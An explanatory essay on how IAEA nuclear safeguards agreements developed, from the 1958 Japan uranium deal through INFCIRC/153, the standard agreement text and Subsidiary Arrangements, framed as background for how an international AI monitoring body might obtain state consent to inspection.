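# Model texts for nuclear safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol, and whether an AI body should use fixed monitoring agreements

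## What is a safeguards agreement, and how were the terms set before there was a standard text?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The agency's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, approves each agreement that allows inspectors into a country. The agency's staff, led by a Director General, carry out the agreements.

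A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one or sometimes several states. It sets out what inspectors may check, what the state must report and how long the agreement lasts. Since 1971 nearly all of these treaties have followed common texts. Before then the IAEA settled terms case by case, usually when someone wanted to buy uranium or a reactor. Proposals for an international body to monitor AI often use the IAEA as a model, and such a body would also need each state's consent before it could inspect anything. The IAEA has obtained consent both through separately negotiated terms and through a common text, so its history is relevant to which approach an AI body should choose.

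### Inspection by consent

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium it receives, holds and ships. The state sends reports based on these accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and sample on site. Seals and surveillance devices help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The technical objective is the "timely detection" of a diversion of "significant quantities" of material. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors cannot stop a diversion by force, so the system relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments.

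The IAEA's founding Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards* by Stieff Research and Development. It lets the Agency apply safeguards to help it provides, to a deal between states if the parties ask, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. It gives inspectors no general right of entry. *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a technical study by IAEA staff for the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, explains that the Agency cannot apply safeguards within a state's jurisdiction without that state's consent, recorded in a specific agreement. Joining the IAEA does not count as accepting inspection. In 1989, the United Arab Emirates, which had no known nuclear activities to inspect, was a member without any safeguards agreement.

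The American proposals of the 1940s, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, called for an international authority that would manage nuclear energy itself, as Ozga (2001) recounts in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*. Analysts of that period considered inspection of national programmes and rejected it as too weak. Governments returned to inspection in the 1950s, knowing the objections, because they could not agree on a stronger system and thought an imperfect one better than none. Each state therefore kept control of its own reactors and could bargain over the Agency's access to them.

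### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

The Agency had no general inspection rules when its first real case arrived. On 23 September 1958 Japan asked for help in buying three tonnes of natural uranium for JRR-3, a ten-megawatt research reactor it planned to build at Tokai. The IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1959) records that Belgium, Canada and the United States submitted sealed tenders, and that Canada offered the metal to the Agency free. The Board accepted Canada's offer but charged Japan $35.50 a kilogram, which was the lowest price quoted in the tenders (Belgium's $34.00) plus $1.50 for handling.

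The request also led to a dispute between governments that accepted IAEA inspection and those that did not, and the Board discussed the request over several months. It approved the agreement with Japan on 7 January 1959 and the supply contract with Canada the next day. The parties signed both on 24 March, six months after the request.

The IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959) contains both contracts and a letter on inspection. Much of the text is ordinary commercial drafting, such as limits on boron and cadmium in parts per million, the choice of a laboratory in Teddington to settle disputes over purity, and a cap on damages if the Agency failed to deliver. The Agency also gave up any claim to inventions arising from the project, on the ground that its part in the project was small. A clause like that is specific to one deal and would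 have to be reconsidered for the next.

The agreement followed the Statute on military use. Japan promised that neither the uranium nor any plutonium made from it would further any military purpose. It also promised not to use the uranium outside the JRR-3 project, or send it abroad, without the Agency's written consent.

The inspection clause was far less specific. It declared the safeguards in the Statute relevant to the project and left the details to the Board, which would settle them "from time to time" after the Director General had consulted Japan. Japan agreed in advance to comply with whatever requirements the Board set. In a dispute, the Board could put its decision into effect at once, even during arbitration.

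Presumably, it was tolerable because of the letter that Sterling Cole, the Director General, sent on the day of signature. The letter set out the first safeguards "in conformity with our consultations with your Government". Japan would report twice a year, on 1 April and 1 October. It would give every fuel element a serial number and state the uranium in each to within half a kilogram. It would send a special report if more than 150 kilograms, about a twentieth of the whole supply, went missing. It would also give three months' notice before the reactor first reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Inspectors would come for that event, and the Agency did not intend to examine the reactor or the uranium before then. Once there, inspectors were to have access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involved the material.

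These arrangements ran only until first criticality. After that, the Agency's general rules would govern reports and inspections if the Agency had finished writing them. If it hadn't, it would send Japan a further set of requirements.

So the parties had to agree on the permitted uses, the reporting schedule, the size of loss that would trigger a special report, the timing of visits and how long these terms would apply. It is difficult to tell how hard Japan pushed on each term, because the published agreements record the outcome but not the opening positions. The generous loss threshold and the absence of early visits could be concessions, or they could equally reflect how little anyone can do with three tonnes of natural uranium before a reactor has irradiated it.

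The Board adopted its first general rules in January 1961. On 2 March 1962 the IAEA told Japan that the Board had cancelled further safeguards against diversion on the JRR-3 project, with immediate effect, because the amount of natural uranium concerned fell within a limit in the new rules. The rules removed the need for most of the inspections that the Agency had spent months designing for the reactor, which first went critical that same year.

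### Item-specific agreements

The Board extended the 1961 rules to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them in 1965 with a revised system, INFCIRC/66 (short for "information circular"). The Board added provisions in 1966 for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 for conversion and fuel fabrication plants. The IAEA issued the final version in 1968 as *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)*.

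INFCIRC/66 gave states some idea in advance of what inspection would involve, but its provisions bound a state only when a safeguards agreement entered into force, and only so far as that agreement incorporated them. In deciding which provisions were relevant, the Board was to weigh the form and amount of the assistance, the character of the individual project and how far the assistance could serve a military purpose. The agreement itself was to "take account of all pertinent circumstances at the time of its conclusion", which meant negotiating each case individually.

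The result was the item-specific agreement, which covers only the facilities, equipment or material on a list. Some of these agreements followed the Japanese pattern, in which the Agency arranged the supply. In others, two states had already made a supply deal and asked the Agency to monitor it. A state could also voluntarily submit a facility to safeguards, but the IAEA explained in 1989 that such a facility or its contents had usually come from a foreign supplier.

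Suppliers thus had a large say in who accepted inspection and what was inspected. The IAEA reported at the time that Canada had made it policy to transfer the safeguards in its bilateral agreements to the Agency, starting with Japan. The United States took a similar approach. In 1965 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in *International Agreements for Cooperation*, considered an amendment that extended the American agreement with Israel to April 1975 and provided for talks on transferring the agreement's safeguards to the IAEA.

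Each agreement had its own inventory, which the Agency kept in three parts. The main part listed the supplied items and any plutonium or other fissionable material later produced from them, including material produced from that material in turn. A subsidiary part listed facilities that were under safeguards only while they contained material from the main part. An inactive part listed material that the Agency had exempted from safeguards or for which it had suspended them. At a state's request, the Agency exempted up to one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. With the Agency's agreement, a state could also release material from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount of the same element.

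Agreements also varied in duration, and under the 1968 rules safeguards could lapse when the agreement expired. In 1973 the Board decided to tie the length of future agreements to the period in which the state actually used the items, and to continue obligations for material produced from them. Its stated reason was "a greater degree of standardization". States' basic promise was not to further "any military purpose", which left room to argue about whether it covered a nuclear explosion that a government called peaceful. In February 1975, the year after India tested such a device, the Director General told the Board that the promise covered nuclear explosives of every kind. Many later agreements stated this explicitly.

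The most serious weakness was that a country could have reactors its agreement did not cover, and better drafting of any single agreement could not fix this. In Israel in 1989, the Agency safeguarded a five-megawatt research reactor and some heavy water from the United States. A larger reactor in the Negev desert, of 26 megawatts, was outside the agreement, so Israel could honour every clause it had signed while inspectors learned nothing about that reactor.

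### What Article III changed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on their territory or under their control. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. An agreement with this scope is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA).

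Joining the treaty now obliged a state to accept inspections, whether or not it had bought anything, and the duty covered reactors it had built entirely by itself as well as imported ones. The new undertaking was narrower in one respect, because an item-specific agreement bars all military use of the listed items, while a CSA bars diversion to nuclear weapons and other explosive devices. Under a CSA, a state can withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the Agency.

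The number of states involved also grew. By 31 March 1971, according to the IAEA's report for that year, 68 governments had joined the treaty and another 31 had signed it. Article III.4 set deadlines for their negotiations. Talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, which works out at 1 September 1970. A state that joined after that had to begin talks by the day it deposited its ratification. In either case, the agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The IAEA noted in 1971 that for most of the early parties this meant the end of February 1972.

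The 1958 agreement for three tonnes of uranium took six months, which suggested that agreements under the NPT could be slow too, although the Agency was still writing its first rules in 1958. INFCIRC/66 would not have helped much, because it required the Board to fit each agreement to a project, and the NPT was not organised around projects. Article III of the NPT specified what safeguards had to cover, left the rest to "an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA, and set no penalty for concluding that agreement late. By a 1972 count, the IAEA had concluded agreements with 25 of the 73 states that had ratified the treaty and was negotiating with 31 more.

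The Agency's answer was to settle most of the content once, in a committee open to all its members. Talks with individual states did not have to wait for the committee to finish: in July 1970 and again in February 1971 the IAEA Board authorised the Director General to negotiate from the parts that were ready. From the committee's work came the order of documents that still governs NPT safeguards:

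1. The treaty. Article III of the NPT obliges a non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement and sets the deadline.
2. The guidelines. These are INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA reprinted in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. On 20 April 1971 the IAEA Board asked the Director General to use them as the basis for negotiation. They bind no state by themselves.
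3. The standard text. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, known as GOV/INF/276, turns the guidelines into treaty articles, with dotted lines where the name of the state goes.
4. The signed agreement. The Board approves it, the state and the Agency sign it, and from its entry into force it binds them both. The Board approved the first two, with Finland and Austria, on 9 June 1971.
5. The Subsidiary Arrangements. In this confidential document the state and the Agency agree how inspectors will carry out the procedures, with an attachment for each facility. Item-specific agreements have Subsidiary Arrangements too, and in both systems much of the practical detail of inspection is in them.

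## How did nearly fifty states agree on INFCIRC/153?

The IAEA Board created the Safeguards Committee at a special meeting on 1 and 2 April 1970, less than a month after the NPT took effect. The Committee was to advise the Board on the content of the agreements that Article III of the treaty required. Every member of the Agency could attend and send its views (IAEA, 1970). The Committee had to send the Board a first report before 25 August so that the Agency would have a position when talks with the earliest parties were due.

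The State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970) describes how Spain, with help from India, tried to widen even this limited task by having the Committee revise the whole safeguards system. Brazil and Argentina liked the idea because they wanted to keep the IAEA's part in the NPT small. Japan, Australia, South Africa and even Italy, which had co-sponsored the rival American and British resolution, were sympathetic. The three sponsors offered a statement that the Committee would consider the consequences for other safeguards after it had finished with the NPT, and the Americans agreed to delete three references to the treaty from the preamble. India then dropped its text. A general revision would have reopened rules for states that had no intention of joining the treaty, and the Committee had only months to work.

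The Committee met 82 times between 12 June 1970 and 10 March 1971, under Kurt Waldheim of Austria, then J. A. K. Quartey of Ghana and finally Bruno Straub of Hungary. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), Straub told reporters in February that the Committee had reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote. The Board approved the Committee's third and last report, on finance, on 20 April 1971.

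### Four camps

In *Safeguards*, a set of recollections by five participants, West Germany's representative in Vienna sorted the delegations into four groups (Ungerer, 1971). Governments with almost no nuclear activities had already ratified the NPT and wanted a quick result so that they could meet the treaty's deadlines. Some others sided with them and would have accepted reusing the existing system. Industrial states such as West Germany and Japan had signed but would not ratify until they had seen the inspection terms, and they wanted new rules that took account of newer techniques.

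The industrial states were divided over Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which six Western European countries ran their own inspection system. Its members expected the IAEA to work through that system. Countries outside it, including Japan, wanted the same treatment. The fourth group consisted of states that had not signed the NPT and did not want to pay for it. Some developing countries that were parties to the treaty took the same position on payment.

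The states withholding ratification had the most to bargain with, because the IAEA would have had rather little to inspect if West Germany and Japan had refused to join. *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971), a secret CIA memorandum written three weeks after the Committee finished, predicted that more than half of all inspections would take place in the advanced non-nuclear-weapon states.

### The state's accounts and the inspector's access

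In the Agency's first draft, safeguards were a means of preventing diversion. Australia objected that only a state could prevent it. Ozga found in the Committee's records that Japan wanted each government to establish for itself that nobody had diverted material, and the Agency to verify that finding. Kratzer, the delegate from the US Atomic Energy Commission, held that a finding of no diversion had to rest on objective evidence, not on what the inspected party supplied. But he also thought it impractical for the Agency to keep every plant's accounts itself, since this would cost more than it could afford and intrude further on operators.

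The result is in paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153. Each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the Agency verifies the system's findings. This verification must include "independent measurements and observations". The Agency must also take account of how well the national system works, so a government with good accounts can expect fewer inspections. The text no longer mentions prevention. The compromise also helped with Euratom, at least on paper, because if every government had an accounting system between its plants and the IAEA, Japan's position would resemble that of a Euratom member.

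West Germany had been pressing since 1967 for inspection at "strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors can most easily measure, contain or observe material. The Soviet Union first rejected this approach but, according to Ozga, changed its mind when West German officials persuaded it that their country's accession depended on it. In the Committee, West Germany and South Africa proposed to confine inspectors to these points unless a state reported an abnormal loss and the Agency could justify going further. The United States pointed out that an abnormal loss might not appear in a state's report. A government diverting its own plutonium would be unlikely to report the loss.

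Under paragraph 76, routine inspectors may visit only the strategic points listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements, and may examine the records. Until that list exists, they can go wherever the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. If the Agency considers its information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection. It needs the state's agreement to enter additional places, but the Board can call on the state to act without delay if the matter is urgent.

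Much of this argument was about industrial espionage. The CIA noted that West Germany and Japan feared the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty exempted from inspection, would use safeguards to learn commercial secrets. The Director General's draft already required the Agency to take every precaution with confidential information, but industrial states wanted specific limits as well. Italy proposed leaving blueprints out of the design information. West Germany, Japan and Britain wanted the Agency to see operating reports only on request. Hungary warned that too much stress on minimising verification would make the system less effective.

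The Committee rejected Italy's proposal and partly accommodated the other three governments. Plants keep operating records, but the state sends only concise explanatory notes with its accounting reports. The Agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and only the Board and staff who need the details may receive them. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where the Agency examines them. The state can also request a separate accounting area around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves it.

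The Committee also rejected a proposal that the Agency verify all available information about where a state held nuclear material. Australia imagined two governments on bad terms, one of which "informed" the Agency that the other was stockpiling weapons-grade fuel. The Agency would then have to start something like a police investigation, which Australia thought went beyond the treaty. The worry about malicious tips was reasonable, but rejecting the proposal left inspectors more dependent on what each state chose to declare.

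### Ore, inspectors and notice

Uranium producers wanted safeguards to begin late in the chain from mine to reactor. The United States and the Agency's staff proposed starting with uranium concentrate, the product of ore-processing plants, because they considered uranium significant from that stage on. South Africa rejected this outright. Australia, Portugal and Turkey also wanted to exempt ores and ore processing.

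The producers got most of what they wanted in paragraphs 33 and 34. Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant that produced it. Before then, a state reports only its imports and its exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and not even these if the material is for a specifically non-nuclear use. A country whose only nuclear industry is mining therefore has nothing to inspect, which Ungerer counted among the advantages for developing countries. South Africa, which helped to write the exemption, had declined to sign the NPT and so was not accepting these terms.

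Governments wanted a veto over inspectors, while the Agency needed some protection against a state that rejected every name. Under paragraphs 9 and 85, the Director General proposes an inspector and gives details such as nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can also object later to someone it has accepted. In either case, the Agency must propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

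The United States wanted inspectors to be able to arrive on 24 hours' notice. Japan and West Germany preferred longer notice, and Japan tried to abolish unannounced visits. The final text requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of sealed stores and processing plants that contain plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The Agency may also make some routine inspections without warning, but must try to minimise the practical difficulties for operators.

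### The ceilings on routine inspection

The older system set no comparable limit on access during inspections, and many delegations wanted to know in advance how much inspection they were accepting. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 therefore sets a yearly maximum on inspection, which depends on the type of facility and the material in it.

The calculation is in effective kilograms, and one kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 3 per cent as 0.0009. Natural uranium counts as one ten-thousandth of its weight. In the formulas, *E* is the facility's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms.

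A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days. The limits are:

- For any facility with *E* of five or less, one routine inspection a year.
- For larger reactors and sealed stores, one sixth of a man-year each, or 50 man-days.
- For other facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, 30 × √*E* man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days.
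- For all remaining facilities, one third of a man-year plus 0.4 × *E* man-days, or 100 + 0.4*E*.

The table applies these rules to facilities of plausible but invented sizes. For simplicity, it ignores the plutonium that builds up in reactor fuel and the uranium that a reprocessing plant recovers.

| Facility | Nuclear material | *E* | Yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research reactor | 4 kg of uranium at 90% | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | One inspection |
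| Larger research reactor | 10 kg of uranium at 90% | 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 | 50 man-days |
| Low-enriched fuel plant | 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 3% | 400,000 × 0.03² = 360 | 100 + 0.4 × 360 = 244 man-days |
| Reprocessing plant | 2,500 kg of plutonium a year | 2,500 | 30 × √2,500 = 1,500 man-days |

Japan's three tonnes of natural uranium for JRR-3 would have counted as 0.3 effective kilograms when fresh, and so would have been subject to one inspection a year. At the other extreme, keeping one inspector in a reprocessing plant around the clock takes three man-days a day, or 1,095 a year. The plant in the table could receive that much inspection and some additional visits.

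The square root favours large plutonium plants. If the plant quadrupled its throughput, the ceiling would only double, but a 1 per cent error in its accounts would hide four times as much plutonium.

Kratzer explained that the Agency can pool its inspection allowance within each class of facility. For a country with six power reactors, the Agency has a total of 300 man-days, which it may divide unevenly among them. The state can ask for consultations if it thinks one site is being inspected too much. These figures are maximums, and the text requires the Agency to do no more than is needed for effective safeguards. The actual effort depends partly on the quality of the national accounts, the form of the material and the state's nuclear links with other countries. The limits do not cover special inspections.

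### Who would pay

The Committee left finance until last, and for a time disagreement over it looked likely to undo the agreements on inspection. The CIA expected the safeguards budget to rise from $1.8 million in 1971 to $5.7 million in 1975. Delegates considered charging the Agency's own budget, the inspected states, or the nuclear-weapon states, as the treaty's main beneficiaries. France and the developing countries objected to paying for a programme that they said would not benefit them. American law barred the United States from paying more than a third of inspection costs.

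The Committee decided to fund safeguards from the Agency's regular budget, to which all members contribute, with a discount for poorer members. Under a 1971 IAEA resolution, a member qualified if its net national product per head was less than one third of the average for the ten members with the highest figures. It then paid either half its normal share of current safeguards costs or 16.9 per cent of its contribution to the Agency's other expenses, whichever was smaller. Its minimum payment was its 1971 rate of assessment applied to the 1971 safeguards budget. The other members covered the rest in proportion to their ordinary rates.

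Suppose a poor country's rate is 0.1 per cent. Its minimum payment for safeguards is 0.1 per cent of $1.8 million, or $1,800. The IAEA proposed to collect $2,443,000 for safeguards in 1972 and $12,949,000 for everything else. Half the country's normal share of safeguards costs would be about $1,220, which is below the minimum, so it pays $1,800. If safeguards costs reach $5.7 million and the other expenses stay the same, half its share is $2,850, and 16.9 per cent of its share of the other expenses is about $2,190. It pays the lower amount, $2,190, instead of its full $5,700 share of safeguards costs.

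The 16.9 per cent figure in the formula applies to each member's own contribution, although the CIA memorandum described it as a cap on the developing countries' share of the whole safeguards budget. The political effect was similar. Poor countries knew their bills would grow slowly, and the advanced non-nuclear-weapon states felt they would pay an unfair share of the cost of their own inspections. The IAEA's *Annual Report* (1971) records that the Board endorsed the arrangement and noted France's disagreement. By 1977, 84 members qualified for relief under a supplemented version of the rules (IAEA, 1977). States outside the Agency had to repay its inspection costs in full, and this is one of a few points on which the later treaty text offers alternatives.

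### Why the bargaining took place once

If the Agency had negotiated these disputes one state at a time, every government with a nuclear industry would have had a reason to wait and see what the others obtained. Japan had already announced that it would neither complete its negotiations nor ratify the treaty until the Euratom states had done so. A common text reduced the gain from waiting, because a concession to West Germany on strategic points was also a concession to Japan. Some reason to wait remained, since Ungerer expected Euratom to need an adapted version. Several important states made equal treatment a condition of ratification, though the results may not have been equal. The Agency could not have settled finance state by state, because every discount for one member raised the bill for others.

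There were also practical reasons to admit members that had not joined the NPT, since they would share the cost and those on the Board would have to approve the agreements. But governments that did not plan to accept the terms could then help to weaken them, as South Africa did over uranium concentrate.

Ozga concludes that the negotiators sought the widest possible acceptance and gave up too much control to get it. Ungerer wrote that if the talks had failed, several countries would have found ratification difficult or impossible. He represented one of those countries, so he was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in presenting its demands as the least it could accept. The negotiators made real concessions on access and information, but a stricter text without West Germany and Japan would probably have been worse for inspection than the Committee's text.

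Fifty delegations can't easily draft a treaty together, and they seem to have done much of the work outside the Board room. Kelly, the British delegate, recalled that people stopped confronting each other there and took their disagreements to the lounge and nearby restaurants. He once received a draft marked "MK:0810", apparently the author's initials and the time he had finished it, and replied the next morning with one marked "PK:0635". At the end the delegates sang a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!"

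Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, was less sure that the states had agreed. He wrote that on a number of occasions "not everyone concerned shared the same understanding" of what they had agreed to put in the document. He blamed the size of the negotiation and the lack of time, which had kept technical experts and the Agency's staff from agreeing on how to interpret some principles. He thought the paragraphs on inspection frequency might have been different if the discussion had been longer. Much now depended on the Subsidiary Arrangements.

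For example, two of his colleagues described strategic points differently in the same issue of the magazine. Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA would define the points jointly, while Kratzer wrote that the Agency selected them in advance. Both could cite INFCIRC/153. Under that document, the Agency examines a plant's design to select the points, but the list becomes binding through Subsidiary Arrangements, which the state must also accept.

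## What does the standard agreement fix, and what does it leave to negotiation?

INFCIRC/153 only describes the clauses of an agreement, and most of its paragraphs begin with a phrase such as "The Agreement should provide". The IAEA's standard text, GOV/INF/276, contains the clauses themselves. Under paragraph 53 of INFCIRC/153, for example, an agreement should require the state to keep its records for at least five years. Article 53 of the standard text reads, "Records shall be retained for at least five years."

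The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) dates the publication of GOV/INF/276 to 22 August 1974, but most of the document's wording was older. Iran had signed an agreement in June 1973 that matches the document almost word for word.

According to *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013), a government that needs an agreement asks the Secretariat, the Agency's staff, for a text. The Secretariat prepares a draft from the existing models, and the two sides consult "if necessary". A government that wants different terms therefore has to ask for changes to a complete draft whose terms other states have already accepted.

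### The fixed articles

The standard text has 98 articles. The first 26 contain the legal undertakings, and the rest contain the inspection procedures and definitions. Most articles have no blanks except the state's name.

Article 1 takes its scope from Article III of the NPT, so the parties do not negotiate a list of reactors to cover. Under Article 41, the Agency keeps one inventory of all safeguarded material in the country, whatever its origin.

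The accounting rules divide nuclear plants into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure everything that enters and leaves, and to take stock of what is there. Article 67 lists the entries in the account. Suppose a fuel plant starts the period with 10,000 kg of uranium:

1. It receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,800 kg, so its books should show 10,200 kg.
2. It measured one delivery at 5 kg less than the supplier had stated. Correcting for this gives 10,195 kg.
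3. The staff take stock and find 10,180 kg.
4. The remaining 15 kg is "material unaccounted for".

Under Article 30, the technical conclusion of the Agency's verification is the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for, with its margin of error. A gap of 15 kg is unremarkable if measurement errors could add up to 20 kg, but the Agency needs an explanation if they could add up to only 5 kg.

The reporting deadlines are also the same for every state. A state sends its first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It reports later changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. It reports the results of each stocktaking within 30 days. The Agency sends the state a statement of the book inventory twice a year.

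Inspectors make ad hoc, routine and special inspections. They use ad hoc inspections mainly to check the first report and international shipments. The fixed articles set out the access rules, notice periods and yearly ceilings that the Committee negotiated.

Under Article 19, the Board can act if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no ...". It does not have to prove that the state diverted material. The Board can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council and suspend the state's privileges as a member of the Agency, but it must give the state a reasonable opportunity to reassure it. According to Rockwood, by 2013 the Board had reported non-compliance to the Council under five agreements, all of them comprehensive, with Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Romania and Libya. The reports on Romania and Libya were for information only.

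Most other disputes can go to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side delays for more than 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment. The decision binds both sides, but a state cannot use arbitration to challenge a finding under Article 19. Rockwood explains that the agreements need this clause because national courts have no jurisdiction over the Agency, and the International Court cannot hear a case to which the Agency is a party. Nobody had used the procedure by 2013.

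Article 26 keeps the agreement in force as long as the state belongs to the NPT. It does not provide for safeguards to continue after the state leaves on plutonium it produced while a member. In this respect the standard text is weaker than the newer item-specific agreements.

Some fixed articles allow individual arrangements later. A state and the Agency can agree to change the inspection ceilings if the Board considers the change reasonable. If a state decides that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, it must work out an arrangement with the Agency, and the Director General must report the arrangement to the Board. The two sides can also agree on different procedures for giving notice of imports and exports. By contrast, if the Board raises the quantities of material that states may exempt from safeguards, it must do so "for uniform application".

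### Five articles with a choice

Five articles offer alternatives. The standard text has a footnote to each one that explains when to use which version.

| Article | Options | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10, privileges and immunities | The state applies the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities, or grants the same protections without having accepted that agreement | Status: whether the state has accepted the general agreement |
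| 15, costs | The state and the Agency each pay their own expenses, or the state repays the Agency's expenses | Status: whether the state is a member of the IAEA |
| 23, earlier safeguards agreements | Suspend safeguards under them, or omit the article | Status: whether the article is relevant to the state |
| 24, amendment | Every amendment takes effect in the same way as the original agreement, or some or all amendments follow a simplified procedure | The state's requirements or preferences |
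| 25, entry into force | On written notice that the state has met its domestic legal requirements, or on signature | The state's preference |

Both versions of Article 10 give inspectors immunity from arrest and from legal action over their official work, and protect their papers and baggage. A government can move from one version of Article 10 or 15 to the other by accepting the general agreement or joining the IAEA, but it cannot choose the members' terms on cost without joining.

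Article 23 suspends older safeguards so that they don't apply alongside the new ones. The Agency carries out the suspension through a separate protocol, and any other country that is party to the older agreement must also consent. The guidelines had made this clause partly a matter of the state's preference, since paragraph 24 of INFCIRC/153 applies only where the state "desires such a provision to appear". The footnote in the standard text provides only that the article may be omitted if it is not relevant.

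Omitting Article 23 lowers the number of every later article by one, which can confuse anyone comparing agreements. The small quantities protocol, a short form for states with little or no nuclear material, uses the lower numbers, so it cites the exemption limits as Article 36, although they are in Article 37 of the full text.

Once a state's status is clear, it has choices only under Articles 24 and 25, and neither article affects what inspectors can see. These choices may be limited in practice, because a constitution that requires parliamentary approval can rule out entry into force on signature. Both sides must agree to any amendment, whichever procedure the state chose.

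The standard text made a few substantive changes to INFCIRC/153. INFCIRC/153 provided for entry into force only by written notice, and the standard text added signature as an alternative. INFCIRC/153 also made the IAEA responsible for the cost of any extra measurements or samples that inspectors request, but only for member states. The standard text extended this to non-members.

### Three clauses compared

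The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) shows how the standard agreement was applied to one state. The table compares two standard clauses that appear unchanged in Iran's agreement with one that does not.

| Subject | INFCIRC/153 | Standard text | Iran's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic undertaking | Paragraph 1: the agreement "should contain" an undertaking "by the State to accept safeguards" | Article 1: a blank for the name, then "undertakes" and "to accept safeguards" | Article 1: "The Government of Iran undertakes" and "to accept safeguards" |
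| Routine inspections | Paragraph 76: "access only to the strategic points specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements" | Article 76: the same words | Article 76: the same words |
| Older promises not to use items for any military purpose | Paragraph 24: the promise continues for projects that the Agency assisted | Article 23: the same rule | Article 23: the promise continues under "those and other agreements" |

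Iran took the version of Article 10 for states that had not accepted the general agreement on privileges, and the version of Article 15 for members. It chose entry into force by written notice, so the agreement was signed on 19 June 1973 but took effect only on 15 May 1974. Iran also left out a simplified amendment procedure, so any change, even to a technical reporting rule, would have to take effect in the same way as the agreement itself.

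Iran's version of Article 23 is stricter on Iran than the standard text. Iran's older promises ruled out every military use of the items they covered, including uses such as submarine propulsion that a comprehensive agreement permits. Article 23 preserves those promises whether or not the Agency had assisted the project. Iran signed before the Agency published the standard text, so the wording may come from an earlier draft rather than from either side asking for a special term.

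### What moved into the Subsidiary Arrangements

The clause on routine inspections is identical in all three documents, but it refers to a list in the Subsidiary Arrangements that differs from country to country. The standard text leaves a good deal to this document:

- the strategic points that routine inspectors may visit;
- the loss of material that requires a special report;
- the records that each plant must keep;
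- the deadline for sending designs of new plants;
- whether the Agency may install its own equipment and apply seals;
- how often the Agency tells the state its inspection results.

The IAEA published the loss threshold for Japan's uranium in 1959. Under the standard text, the threshold for a plant is in a confidential attachment.

Besides the facility attachments, the Subsidiary Arrangements have a General Part for the whole country. There can also be attachments for places such as hospitals and universities that use small amounts of nuclear material. The IAEA's model for the General Part, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), is another form with blanks. Much of it is administrative, such as which office will receive the Agency's letters, whether they go through the state's mission in Vienna, and which forms to use.

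The model also gives exact deadlines where the agreement is vague. The agreement requires a special report "without delay", and the model requires one within 72 hours of the event. For imports, the agreement calls for notice as far ahead as possible, while the model sets a minimum of seven days before anyone unpacks the material. The model gives a state 30 days to say that it disagrees with an Agency statement.

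The facility attachments contain the terms that matter most to a plant's operator. According to Rockwood, they include the strategic points and the frequency of routine inspections, within the yearly ceilings. Under the model General Part, the attachments also specify how often the plant takes inventory, which losses require a special report and which design changes count as significant.

### Who negotiates the details, and how long it takes

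The Secretariat usually starts negotiations on the Subsidiary Arrangements by sending the state a draft based on standardised texts, before or soon after the safeguards agreement enters into force. For existing plants, the state supplies design information during the talks. The Agency examines it to decide where to draw the material balance areas, which points to use for measurement and where to place seals or cameras. The results go into the attachments. The two sides accept the Subsidiary Arrangements by exchanging letters, and can amend them the same way. The Board approves every safeguards agreement, but it does not have to review or approve these arrangements.

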